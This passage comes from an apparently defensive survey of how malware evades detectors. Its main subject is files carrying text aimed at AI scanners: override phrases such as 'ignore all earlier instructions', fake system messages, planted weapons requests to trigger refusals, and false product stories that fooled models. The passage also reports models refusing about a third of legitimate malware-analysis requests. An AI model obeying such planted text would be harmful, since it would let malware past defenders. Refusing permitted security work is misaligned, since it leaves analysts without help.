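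Analysts also use models interactively. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes setups in which a model operates an analyst's tools and sometimes has permission to run commands on the computer. If such a model followed instructions in a malicious file, it could do more damage than a wrong verdict would.

In all these cases, the analyst's question and the file's contents reach the model as text. Cohen (2026) explains in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a typical scanner pastes the file directly after its own instructions. The model reads both as one run of text and has no dependable way to tell where the instructions stop. Developers can put markers around the file's contents and tell the model not to obey anything inside them, as Choi's system does. But the markers and the warning are also text, and the model may misread them.

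### What an analyst would make of the text

Text aimed at a language model works by its meaning, unlike the bytes that researchers added to fool MalConv. An attacker can write such text without any calculation or access to the model. Because the computer skips comments when it runs a script, putting the text in a comment doesn't change how the malware behaves.

A human analyst can also understand the instructions an attacker writes for a language model. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top tells AI tools that they needn't analyse the file because it only generates prime numbers, but the script contains no code that generates them. An analyst who read the comment would see a lie addressed to a security tool. Honest programmers have little reason to write one, so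 the comment is evidence against the file, unlike stray words in a spam message, which are merely odd.

Some attackers, such as FRUITSHELL's author, try to make the model classify the file as harmless. Others include a request that the model's safety rules forbid, to make it refuse before it analyses the harmful code. Attackers can also bury the harmful part in a large volume of ordinary code, which requires no message to the model.

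### Attempts found in real malware

Fetterman, of Cisco Talos, traced 84 samples in four families of malware that contain text meant to influence automated analysis. Talos collected the samples between January 2025 and July 2026. FRUITSHELL was the earliest, and over the next 15 months its comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) reports that Talos traced one evasion text to a named instructor who teaches simulated attacks. Within 12 months of its first confirmed use by attackers, that text had appeared in unrelated malware. Copying a comment takes almost no effort, so its spread is weak evidence that it works.

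In June 2025, Check Point Research published the first account of a program written to give instructions to the language model inspecting it. Someone had anonymously uploaded the half-finished Windows program to VirusTotal. It contained text telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions and report that there was no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction.

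Later attempts were more elaborate. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware that it links to North Korea. The malware contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired credentials and a full disk, apparently to make the model abandon its analysis. The messages also imitate the markers that an analysis tool might put around a file, so that the model mistakes the attacker's text for the tool's own.

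ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script installed further malware and included a comment with a request for help building a nuclear weapon. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop reading. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) reports a similar case, in which spyware began with fake instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons.

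ESET also mentions a software package that repeated a stock phrase tens of thousands of times. Its author presumably hoped to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, before the harmful code began.

These finds show what the attackers intended, but neither ESET nor SentinelLABS reports that the text misled a model. The targets may not have been using one.

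### Claims of innocence under test

Fetterman found that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The average over all techniques would be lower, and even after a favourable run, another check might still stop the file before it causes an infection. But the addition can be worth including even with a low success rate, because it takes the attacker no effort.

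Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that the company found in March on Workers, its service for running customers' code on its network. The scripts contained thousands of lines assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe. To test the effect of such comments, Cloudflare's researchers took 100 scripts that the company had already confirmed as malicious or abusive, about half of them for phishing, and inserted between 1 and 1,000 comments at random points in each. They then made 18,400 calls to seven models. The table shows the share of scripts that each model flagged.

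| Model | No added comments | 20 comments | 1,000 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier 1 | 67% | 67% | 76% |
| Frontier 2 | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| Frontier 3 | 62% | 67% | 75% |
| Non-frontier 1 | 90% | 67% | 72% |
| Non-frontier 2 | 65% | 75% | 91% |
| Non-frontier 3 | 72% | 67% | 68% |
| Non-frontier 4 | 59% | 65% | 72% |
| Average | 68% | 67% | 75% |

Cloudflare doesn't name the models, but the "frontier" ones were flagship systems and the others were faster and cheaper. Twenty comments badly misled one of the cheaper models, made another slightly less accurate, and either had no effect on the rest or made them more likely to flag the scripts. A thousand comments usually backfired because the models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud. One model flagged 68% of the scripts when they contained 1,000 comments in English and 82% when the comments were in Russian.

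The test included no harmless scripts, so it can't show whether the models became better at recognising malicious scripts or just more likely to flag anything strange. At the highest volumes, two of the frontier models sometimes refused to answer or returned garbled text. A pipeline that blocks a script only after a clear "malicious" verdict would let those scripts through.

### A false explanation that fits the evidence

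An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) took 50 malicious Windows programs and added to each a false account of its purpose, leaving the suspicious features in plain view. Each account presented the program as a legitimate product whose ordinary work would explain those features.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro called 35 of the 50 programs malicious before the alteration, and called 30 of those 35 benign afterwards. Explicit orders to change the verdict, added to the same programs, changed no verdicts to benign. In an earlier comparison, an explanation that only claimed a harmless purpose changed 14 of the 35 verdicts to benign, while one that accounted for the suspicious features changed 29. Gemini also changed its verdict to benign on 16 of 40 malicious Linux programs, whose features fitted the explanation less well.

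Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did better and called none of the 35 altered Windows programs benign. But GPT-5.5 Pro gave 25 of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 15. Choi and colleagues had chosen the 35 based on Gemini's original verdicts, so the other two models may have rated some of them only suspicious even before they were altered. A milder verdict can still help an attacker if analysts work through the most serious alerts first.

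*ALIBI* weakens the assumption that an analyst would always treat the added text as a sign that the file is malicious. A false statement to an AI tool about prime numbers is clearly deliberate, but analysts expect to find an ordinary product description inside a program. Choi and colleagues did not test analysts. A careful one could check the publisher's digital signature or see what the program does when it runs, but a hurried one might accept the description. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), which studies how models look for security flaws in code, gives similar evidence. It cites evidence that leading models now resist adversarial comments, but its own attack deceives them with harmless-looking context.

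### Provoked refusals

Cohen tested whether a file from the Shai-Hulud worm, which spreads through shared code packages, could provoke a refusal from language models. The file began with text designed to resemble a forbidden request, followed by the disguised malware. Cohen gave it to several models in the ways people normally use them: through a chatbot, through an API, inside a coding agent, and on a local computer.

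Every Claude setup blocked the analysis. Gemini's chatbot identified the malware, but Gemini blocked the response over the direct connection. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the disguised code.

According to Cohen, the refusals came from a guardrail, a separate safety layer that monitors a model's inputs and outputs. In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the guardrail replaced its answer with a refusal, so the file had not fooled the model. The attack succeeds only if the scanner then treats the missing answer as a clean result.

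This was one file, and Cohen gives no success rates. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found the opposite in a small study of Claude Opus 4.6. In all seven tests, the model dismissed inert text, some of it related to weapons, as dead code or prompt injection. Differences in the wording of the planted text or in the guardrails may explain the conflicting results.

The same study suggests that a decoy is sometimes unnecessary. The model refused in all three trials with readable code that worked like malware, and in all five trials in which the researchers presented harmless code as a security task. A model that refuses this readily may fail to analyse malware whose author never thought about AI scanners.

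### Harmful code in a very large file

File size made much more difference than comments in Cloudflare's test.

| File size | Number of scripts | Flagged with no added comments | Flagged with 20 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 36 | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| 100–500 KB | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 KB–1 MB | 3 | 70.8% | 63.6% |
| 1–3 MB | 10 | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| Over 3 MB | 33 | 17.6% | 12.3% |

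The largest scripts were mostly code from legitimate software libraries, plus a small harmful part. The largest context window in the test held about 2.8 MB, so no model could process a whole script from the last group at once. Cloudflare shortened 47 scripts to fit, so the models may never have received the harmful lines in some of them. Cloudflare says that models also missed harmful code that did fit, because the ordinary code around it diluted their attention, but it doesn't count the two kinds of failure separately. It also didn't test the same script at several sizes, so the large scripts may have been harder for other reasons.

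File size probably also explains the result behind one of Cloudflare's main claims, that sparse comments are the most effective. The models flagged 53.3% of scripts when comments made up less than 1% of the file, compared with 67.3% of unaltered scripts. Even a large number of comments is a tiny share of a 3 MB file, so this group probably contained disproportionately many very large scripts, which the models mostly missed anyway.

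The table shows that a modestly higher share of large scripts in the under-1% group could explain the drop. Scripts over 3 MB make up a third of the collection. If they made up about half of that group, detection would fall to roughly 53% even if the comments had no effect. When 20 comments were added, the models detected about 67% of all 100 scripts, the same overall rate as without them.

Burying code is also the method for which the comparison with a human analyst is least clear. Nobody reads 3 MB of code line by line. An analyst can recognise a published library, compare it with the official release and concentrate on the differences, but this takes time and the right tools, as does analysing a packed program.

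### Whether readable text is always detectable

Fetterman argues that text aimed at a model must always be plaintext, meaning readable as it stands, and is therefore always detectable. The first claim is nearly true by definition, since the model must be able to read the text for it to affect its output. A defender can search the same extracted text that the model receives, and a comment addressed to AI reviewers is easy to find.

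But somebody has to search for these instructions. The malware with 38 fake system messages reached VirusTotal on 22 May 2026, and a month later none of the service's static engines flagged it. Apple's own protection recognised it, but only by a fingerprint of that exact file, which would not match an altered copy.

A defender also has to recognise the text as hostile. The false product descriptions in *ALIBI* were readable, but they contained no instructions and resembled text that belongs in a program. A search strict enough to catch them would also flag a lot of legitimate software. Even notes addressed to AI tools are not always malicious, and Cloudflare warns against misclassifying legitimate AI applications because of their documentation or instructions.

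Talos's collection of 84 samples can't settle the question, because its researchers find samples partly by searching for text that looks like an attempt at manipulation. They are less likely to find malware whose text doesn't look like that. The argument doesn't apply to buried code at all, because there may be no message to find.

### Treating a file's text only as evidence

Fetterman, Cohen and SentinelLABS all advise defenders to treat text inside a file as material to examine, never as instructions to follow. This is the right rule, but a model may not follow it reliably. Choi and colleagues warned Gemini in the prompt that an attacker might control a file's text and other details, and told it to verify any claims about the file that appeared inside it. The warning was useful, but Gemini still classified 15 of 35 malicious programs (43%) as benign, down from 29.

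Choi and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary software check the claims in a file before the model sees them. If text in a program names a well-known publisher, the software can check whether the publisher's digital signature is present and valid, and pass the result to the model as a separate fact. They did not test a full version of this approach. The approach should work well for claims about who made a program, but a signature cannot confirm what the program is for. Many harmless programs also have no signature, so an unverified claim is weak evidence of malice.

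Cloudflare recommends deleting comments from a script before the model reads it. This removes the notices Cloudflare studied, although the company published no test of the remedy. It doesn't help with compiled programs, where the added text sits among the program's data. Deleting comments also discards a useful clue, so a defender should search them first.

Another option is to let the model describe the evidence and leave the verdict to fixed rules. Choi tested this on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs with six models. Each model listed claims about a program and gave each claim a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A formula then added up the score:

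S = Σ w(category) × m(severity).

Here w is a fixed weight, such as 2.2 for suspicious function calls or −1.5 for signs of legitimacy. The value of m rises from 0.55 for the lowest severity to 1.5 for the highest. A high total leads to a malicious verdict.

The formula shows how each claim affected the verdict, but it was less accurate than asking the model directly, by between 3.7 and 20.9 percentage points depending on the model. Choi didn't test it against false stories, and it has no obvious protection from them. A claim of suspicious function calls with severity 4 adds 2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75 to the score. If a false story led the model to record two signs of legitimacy with severity 3, for which m is 1, they would subtract 3.0 and cancel the suspicious evidence, much as harmless words do in a spam filter.

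### When the model gives no answer

Cohen recommends that a scanner treat a refusal as a missing result and send the file to other software or a person. An attacker then loses most of the benefit of provoking a refusal. The same rule can cover the garbled answers that Cloudflare saw. It is also easy to adopt because it doesn't require making the model harder to manipulate.

Models refuse a lot of legitimate security work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that they refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis. At that rate, a scanner would refuse 343 of every 1,000 files without any effort by an attacker, too many for most teams to examine by hand. Sending refused files to a second model first would leave fewer for analysts, since several models in Cohen's test read the same file without difficulty. An attacker could still provoke refusals to fill the analysts' queue.

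Buried code needs a different response because the model still answers, but without detecting the harmful part. Cloudflare suggests that when software has to shorten a script, it should cut standard library code first and keep the code specific to that script. It also suggests asking the model about a particular kind of abuse, such as phishing, rather than about abuse in general. It gives no figures for how much either measure helps.

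Other checks remain useful because they don't interpret the text. In the Shai-Hulud case, the package was supposed to contain only descriptions of data types, but it ran a program as soon as somebody installed it. A simple rule can catch that regardless of what the comments contain.

But such checks can have their own weaknesses. The alterations in *ALIBI* also got 10 of 39 programs past Windows Defender, which had detected them before. Choi and colleagues attribute this to changes in the file's structure, since Defender doesn't interpret the story. Running the program in a sealed environment avoids both problems if the program reveals its harmful behaviour there, because the added text doesn't change what the program does.

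## Making detectors harder to evade and adding human review

A defender can change what the detector relies on so that an attacker's alterations no longer lower the score it gives a malicious input. Ways to do this include retraining on altered malware, converting text to a standard form, and keeping a file's text separate from a language model's instructions. Or the defender can leave the detector unchanged and add a second check, such as a sandbox, another detector or a human analyst. A changed detector can still miss alterations its designers did not expect, and a second check can help only with the inputs that reach it.

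### Training on the worst allowed alteration

Adversarial training can be written as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Let A(x) again be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker can use, and let θ stand for the model's adjustable settings. The defender looks for the θ that achieves

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in A(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here y is the correct label, and the loss L grows as the model's score moves away from it. The maximum represents the attacker, who picks the version of each input on which the model does worst. The minimum represents the defender, who looks for model settings that keep the loss low on those versions. In practice, the defender attacks the current model, adds the altered inputs to the training data, retrains, and attacks again.

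Defenders cannot search every combination of alterations to a program, so they train the detector using an attack method that finds evasive versions but not necessarily the most evasive ones. A detector trained against one attack may resist few others. *Mal2GCN* (2021) cites a study in which retraining a malware detector on any one of four attack methods protected it mainly against that method.

For malware, A(x) should contain only programs that still run and still do harm. If the attack method is allowed to delete the code that encrypts a victim's files, it will produce programs that no attacker could use, and the detector will learn to resist alterations that real attackers would never make. These programs would also be mislabeled as malicious, because their harmful code is gone. Even a model that resists everything in A(x) can classify other inputs differently from people, as adversarially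 trained image classifiers did.

### How REPLICANT learns to alter apps

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on Android malware detectors that learns by trial and error. Like the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, it alters an app by adding code fragments taken from harmless apps. At each step, the program reads the features of the partly altered app and either adds another fragment or submits the app to the detector. It receives a large reward when the app evades detection and loses a point for each fragment added and each submission the detector catches, so it learns to evade detection with few fragments and few failed submissions.

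Pierazzi and colleagues' attack starts from scratch on each app and adds whichever fragment lowers the detector's score most. REPLICANT learns a general strategy on a substitute detector, then applies it to new apps and new detectors that return only a verdict. Across 1,764 pairings of substitute and target detectors, it evaded the target 78.8% of the time within 20 submissions. Under the same conditions, the older attack succeeded 65.2% of the time and choosing fragments at random succeeded 59.4% of the time, so the fragments themselves accounted for much of the success.

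McFadden and colleagues used only malware that every detector had caught before it was altered, so these figures exclude ordinary false negatives. They calculated how each fragment would change an app's features instead of building and running every altered app.

### What retraining gains and costs

The researchers hardened seven detectors using REPLICANT, which had full access to each detector's score. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a new attacker against the current detector, added every evasive app it produced during training to the detector's training data, and retrained the detector. They also hardened the same detectors with the older, greedy attack. The table shows how often altered malware evaded the hardened detectors.

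| Attack used in the test | Detectors retrained with REPLICANT | Detectors retrained with the greedy attack |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 62.4% |
| Greedy attack | 16.3% | 35.6% |

Retraining with REPLICANT gave better average protection, even against the greedy attack. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to variety, since a program that is still learning tries many different combinations, while the greedy attack keeps reusing the same few fragments. But one detector, HCC, still missed 51.2% of the apps altered by the greedy attack.

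The hardened detectors were less accurate on ordinary apps at first. McFadden and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 100. Hardening lowered the average F1 in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8. A random forest lost 1.5 points, while a linear model already designed to resist evasion lost 17.9.

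A more serious limit is that hardening gave little protection against fragments that weren't used in it. When detectors were hardened with half of the fragments, REPLICANT evaded them 8.7% of the time using the same half and 91.3% of the time using all of them. Real attackers can take fragments from any harmless app, so defenders should expect an evasion rate closer to 91.3% unless they keep retraining.

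Apps also change over time, so a detector that nobody updates becomes inaccurate even without an attack. McFadden and colleagues therefore compared ways of updating detectors over three years. Monthly updates used the 400 apps the detector was least certain about, with correct labels like those an analyst would supply.

| Method | Average F1 | Altered malware that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
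| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training once | 29.5 | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4% |
| Adversarial training once, then monthly updates that include altered malware | 49.0 | 0.6% |

Correct labels for ordinary apps nearly doubled the F1 but barely reduced evasion. The last row shows improvement on both, but the attackers in this comparison had trained on the original detectors and did not adapt to the hardened ones. In the earlier test, when an attacker did adapt, evasion was 9.9% rather than 0.1%.

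### Evidence that counts in one direction

Adding harmless material helps an attack evade a detector only if that material lowers the attack's score. In the toy spam filter, seven harmless words, each with a weight of −0.5, lowered the scam's score from 3.0 to −0.5. If the owner sets every negative weight to zero, the scam scores 3.0 no matter how many harmless words are added.

Harmless words can then no longer clear an honest message either. Suppose a real customer's email contains the suspicious words with weights of 1.5 and 1.0, along with four harmless words. The original filter gives it

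1.5 + 1.0 − 1.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.0

and delivers it. Without negative weights, it scores 1.0 and the filter blocks it. Raising the threshold to 1 would rescue the email, but would also let milder scams through.

A one-way, or monotone, detector applies the same rule to any set of features. If S is the set of features in the original input and T is anything the attacker adds, then

f(S ∪ T) ≥ f(S).

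*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) restricted neural networks that detect malware to non-negative weights to make them harder to evade. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) loosened the restriction to try to recover lost accuracy.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduced this drawback with a design called MalSets. An ordinary neural network first adds up numbers for all of an app's features, so harmless features can cancel suspicious ones. MalSets turns each feature into a list of 200 numbers and keeps only the largest value in each position. A new feature can raise these values but not lower them, and the final step gives every value a non-negative weight.

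They tested one-way and unrestricted versions of four designs on Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. The F1 figures below are for unaltered apps.

| Design | Unrestricted F1 | One-way F1 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

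None of the five attacks, each allowed to add up to 100 code fragments, got any detected app past the one-way versions. The strongest attack evaded the unrestricted version of MalSets 96.5% of the time.

Part of the accuracy loss is unavoidable. If a harmless app has every feature that a malicious one has, a one-way detector must score the harmless app at least as high, because extra features can't lower the score. Herzog and colleagues found this problem for 32% of the malware when the detector used only 10,000 selected features, but for 3% when it used all of them. MalSets can use every feature, including those that first appeared after training, because it represents each one with a general text model.

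Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much malware attackers alter. When they altered all of it and the altered apps entered the monthly updates, the unrestricted version's F1 fell from 48.1 to 36.7, or to 30.3 if the attacker also tried to keep the apps out of those updates. MalSets stayed at 38.4. A defender who faces few such attacks would give up nearly ten points of F1 for little benefit.

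The rule also covers only additions. A scammer can reduce the toy filter's score to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 without adding anything, by misspelling the two most suspicious words so that the filter no longer recognises them. Herzog and colleagues exclude such removal and disguise from their guarantee.

### Guarantees for a stated set of changes

An experiment can show only that particular attacks failed, whereas a guarantee is a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. The value of a guarantee therefore depends on which attacks it covers.

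In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) call a detector robust if no sequence of changes from a given set of attacker changes can turn a malicious verdict into a harmless one. They prove that a detector is robust if none of these changes can lower the value of any feature and the model's score never falls when a feature's value rises. They also prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a model with this kind of score applied to suitably transformed features.

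The condition on features is easy to overlook. Some features can fall when an attacker adds bytes to a file, even if the attacker removes nothing. For example, if 30 of a file's 100 bytes have a certain value, adding 100 bytes with other values halves that share from 30% to 15%. The EMBER features include measurements of this kind. When Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 malicious files, a one-way neural network using those features resisted all eight on 71.5% of the files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

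They then chose 40 features that an attacker would struggle to lower, such as the number of sections in the file. With these features, the one-way network resisted every attack, but it ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 69.0% of the time, compared with 89.9% for an ordinary network on the same features. A random forest without any guarantee did better on balance. It ranked the malicious file higher 94.6% of the time and resisted attack on 98.5% of files. The guarantee also assumes that the attacker lacks the malware's source code, but the malware's author has it and could lower some of the 40 features by rewriting the program.

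Gimenez and colleagues also trained a network on example attacks to learn which combinations of features attackers cannot lower. For instance, if an attacker swaps one file-opening function for an equivalent one, the total number of calls to the two functions stays the same. The network scored 93.0% on the ranking test and resisted attack on 96.0% of files, but it is not guaranteed to resist changes missing from its examples.

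Other guarantees allow any kind of change but limit its size. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, make 50 randomly altered copies of a file's feature list, classify each copy, and take a majority vote. If p is a cautious lower estimate of the majority's true share, and σ is the amount of noise, they calculate a safe distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In their example, 90 of 100 copies receive the same verdict, p is about 0.78 and σ is 0.3, so R is about 0.23. No change to the feature list smaller than R should alter the verdict.

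This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. The distance is measured between lists of features, and an attacker who adds a large block of code may change those features by much more than R while the malware works as before. The formula also comes from methods that add noise to every input value. Giri and colleagues blank out some features and add noise to a tenth of the rest, so the original proof does not directly apply.

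Their experiments do not settle whether voting makes a detector harder to evade. Malware altered by a code-rewriting tool rarely evaded even an unprotected detector, which caught 99.80% of it, compared with 99.86% for the voting detector. The voting detector did much better when the researchers also added heavy random noise, but random noise is a much weaker test than a deliberate attack.

### Running the file and combining detectors

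Padding a file does not change what it does when run in a sealed environment, but Gimenez and colleagues note that malware can check whether it is in one before doing anything harmful.

Canale examined a design in which a fast detector scores every new program and sends only the suspicious ones to be run. This saves a great deal of work, but a program that evades the fast detector never reaches the test that might have exposed it. A defender can reduce this problem by also running a random sample of the programs that passed. The fast detector can also send on too many harmless programs if they were built with unfamiliar tools. At the usual threshold, Canale's MalConv network would have sent on 29.9% of these, compared with 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools.

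A second detector helps less than it would if the two detectors' mistakes were independent, because files altered to evade one often evade the other. In McFadden and colleagues' tests, apps altered to evade a substitute detector also evaded the real target 43.3% of the time. At that rate, if each detector missed 20% of altered files, 8.7% would evade both, even if the attacker had prepared for only one. With independent mistakes, 4% would evade both.

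The defender also has to decide what to do when the detectors disagree. Treating a file as malicious if either detector flags it can nearly double the number of false positives. Requiring both to flag it reduces false positives, but then the attacker has to evade only one.

Several detectors are harder to evade when each watches a different kind of activity, because an intruder who disguises a program still has to log in, open connections and read data. Canale simulated a company's computer network and compared detectors at a limit of ten false alarms a day. Linking signals about related people, devices and programs raised the detection rate from 62% to 81% for attacks that left traces in several systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks that left traces in one. The simulation had complete records from every system, which real companies rarely have. On real login records from a single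 source, the same methods found an intruder only once within their limit on false alarms.

### Watching for shifts in the data

A threshold chosen for one month's files may be wrong for the next month's. Canale trained a malware detector on three months of files and set its threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1%. Over the following eleven months, the detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but its false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Counting alarms would have revealed the increase sooner than the usual measures of accuracy.

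A drift detector finds inputs unlike those in the training data and sends them to a person, so it might catch an altered file that the main detector has passed. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested attacks designed to evade both detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (August 2026). An attack succeeded only if the main detector classified the malware as harmless and the drift detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual files, which went to an analyst. One of their two collections had 6,212 files for the month, so the analyst would see about 8% of them.

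Larger alterations evaded the main detector more often when it was used alone. On Windows malware, the success rate rose from 77.7% to 100% as the researchers allowed changes up to four times as large. Adding a drift detector called CADE reversed this trend for large alterations. CADE compresses each file's features into a short list of numbers and measures its distance from the centres of the known harmless and known malicious files. The main detector could classify a heavily altered file as clearly harmless, but CADE could still flag it for being far from both centres.

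Alterations designed on an ordinary substitute classifier worked better against another drift detector, Transcendent. Transcendent measures how far a file is from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so it can classify a strange file deep on the harmless side as typical. Attackers could also prepare for CADE by aiming at the centre of the harmless files, which made their success fall more slowly as the alterations grew.

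A drift detector limits how an attacker can alter a file, but an attacker who knows which kind of detector is in use can adapt to it. Yang and colleagues changed feature values rather than real files, which probably made the attacks easier. On the other hand, they assumed the analyst would recognise every malicious file among the 500.

### How much an analyst can review

If a company scans one million harmless files a day with a false positive rate of 0.1%, its detector raises 1,000 false alarms. At three minutes each, reviewing them takes 50 hours, enough to occupy more than six analysts on eight-hour shifts, not counting time spent on real attacks. If the rate drifts to 0.62%, as it did in Canale's test, the review takes 310 hours. A rate of 0.001% would reduce it to half an hour, but the stricter detector would miss more malware.

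Three minutes is a plausible time for a simple case. The experts in Aonzo and colleagues' malware game spent about a minute and a half on each program, with the evidence already collected for them. A packed program or a three-megabyte script would take much longer.

More computing power does not remove this limit. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the computing power needed to process each event stayed about the same, but one detection system, limited to ten false alarms a day, found 32% of attacks, down from 62%. The system had to pick out each attack from ten times as much ordinary activity.

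Hiring more analysts to review alarms does nothing about a successful evasion, because it raises no alarm. The chance that human review stops an evasive file is

P(the file reaches an analyst) × P(the analyst recognises it, given that it does).

Even if the second probability is 95%, review will stop almost nothing when the first is close to zero.

Random checks only slightly raise the chance that an analyst sees an evasive file. Suppose 100 evasive files pass the detector along with a million harmless ones. Checking 1,000 of these files at random would take another 50 hours and have about a one in ten chance of including an evasive one. Checking files that score just below the threshold is more efficient, but only against careless attackers. User reports, records of unusual logins and results from sealed test environments can give analysts better reasons to open a particular file.

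### When a tool gives its verdict first

An alarm usually arrives with a score, the verdicts of other products or a language model's summary, and a busy analyst may accept these without checking. Psychologists call this automation bias. If an analyst working alone would recognise 90% of malicious files, but half the time accepts a tool's mistaken "harmless" verdict without checking, the analyst will catch only 45% of the malicious files the tool missed.

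False alarms encourage the same habit. If ten of 1,010 alarms are real, someone who dismisses all of them will be right 99% of the time and miss all ten attacks. Consulting antivirus verdicts is sensible when they add independent evidence, but a file altered to evade those products would misleadingly appear clean.

An analyst can guard against this by examining some of the evidence and recording a judgement before seeing the tool's verdict. The tool's stated confidence does not always help the analyst choose which verdicts to check. The small language models that Canale trained to sort alarms gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, right or wrong.

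A tool that decides which alarms an analyst sees has even more influence, because the analyst cannot question its verdict on alarms it hides. In Canale's simulation, language models that reviewed every alarm removed about 90% of the false ones. They also closed every alarm for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected, so the analysts saw no sign of those attacks. False but ordinary explanations, such as a note that the support team had authorised a program, led the models to close more alarms.

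Canale then used fixed rules to send the most serious alarms straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was high. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In the first three simulated periods, the model's decisions determined whether analysts would see 25 of the detected attacks, and it hid none of them. In three new periods, it hid four. No human analysts took part, so the results show which attacks would have reached a person but not how many that person would have recognised.
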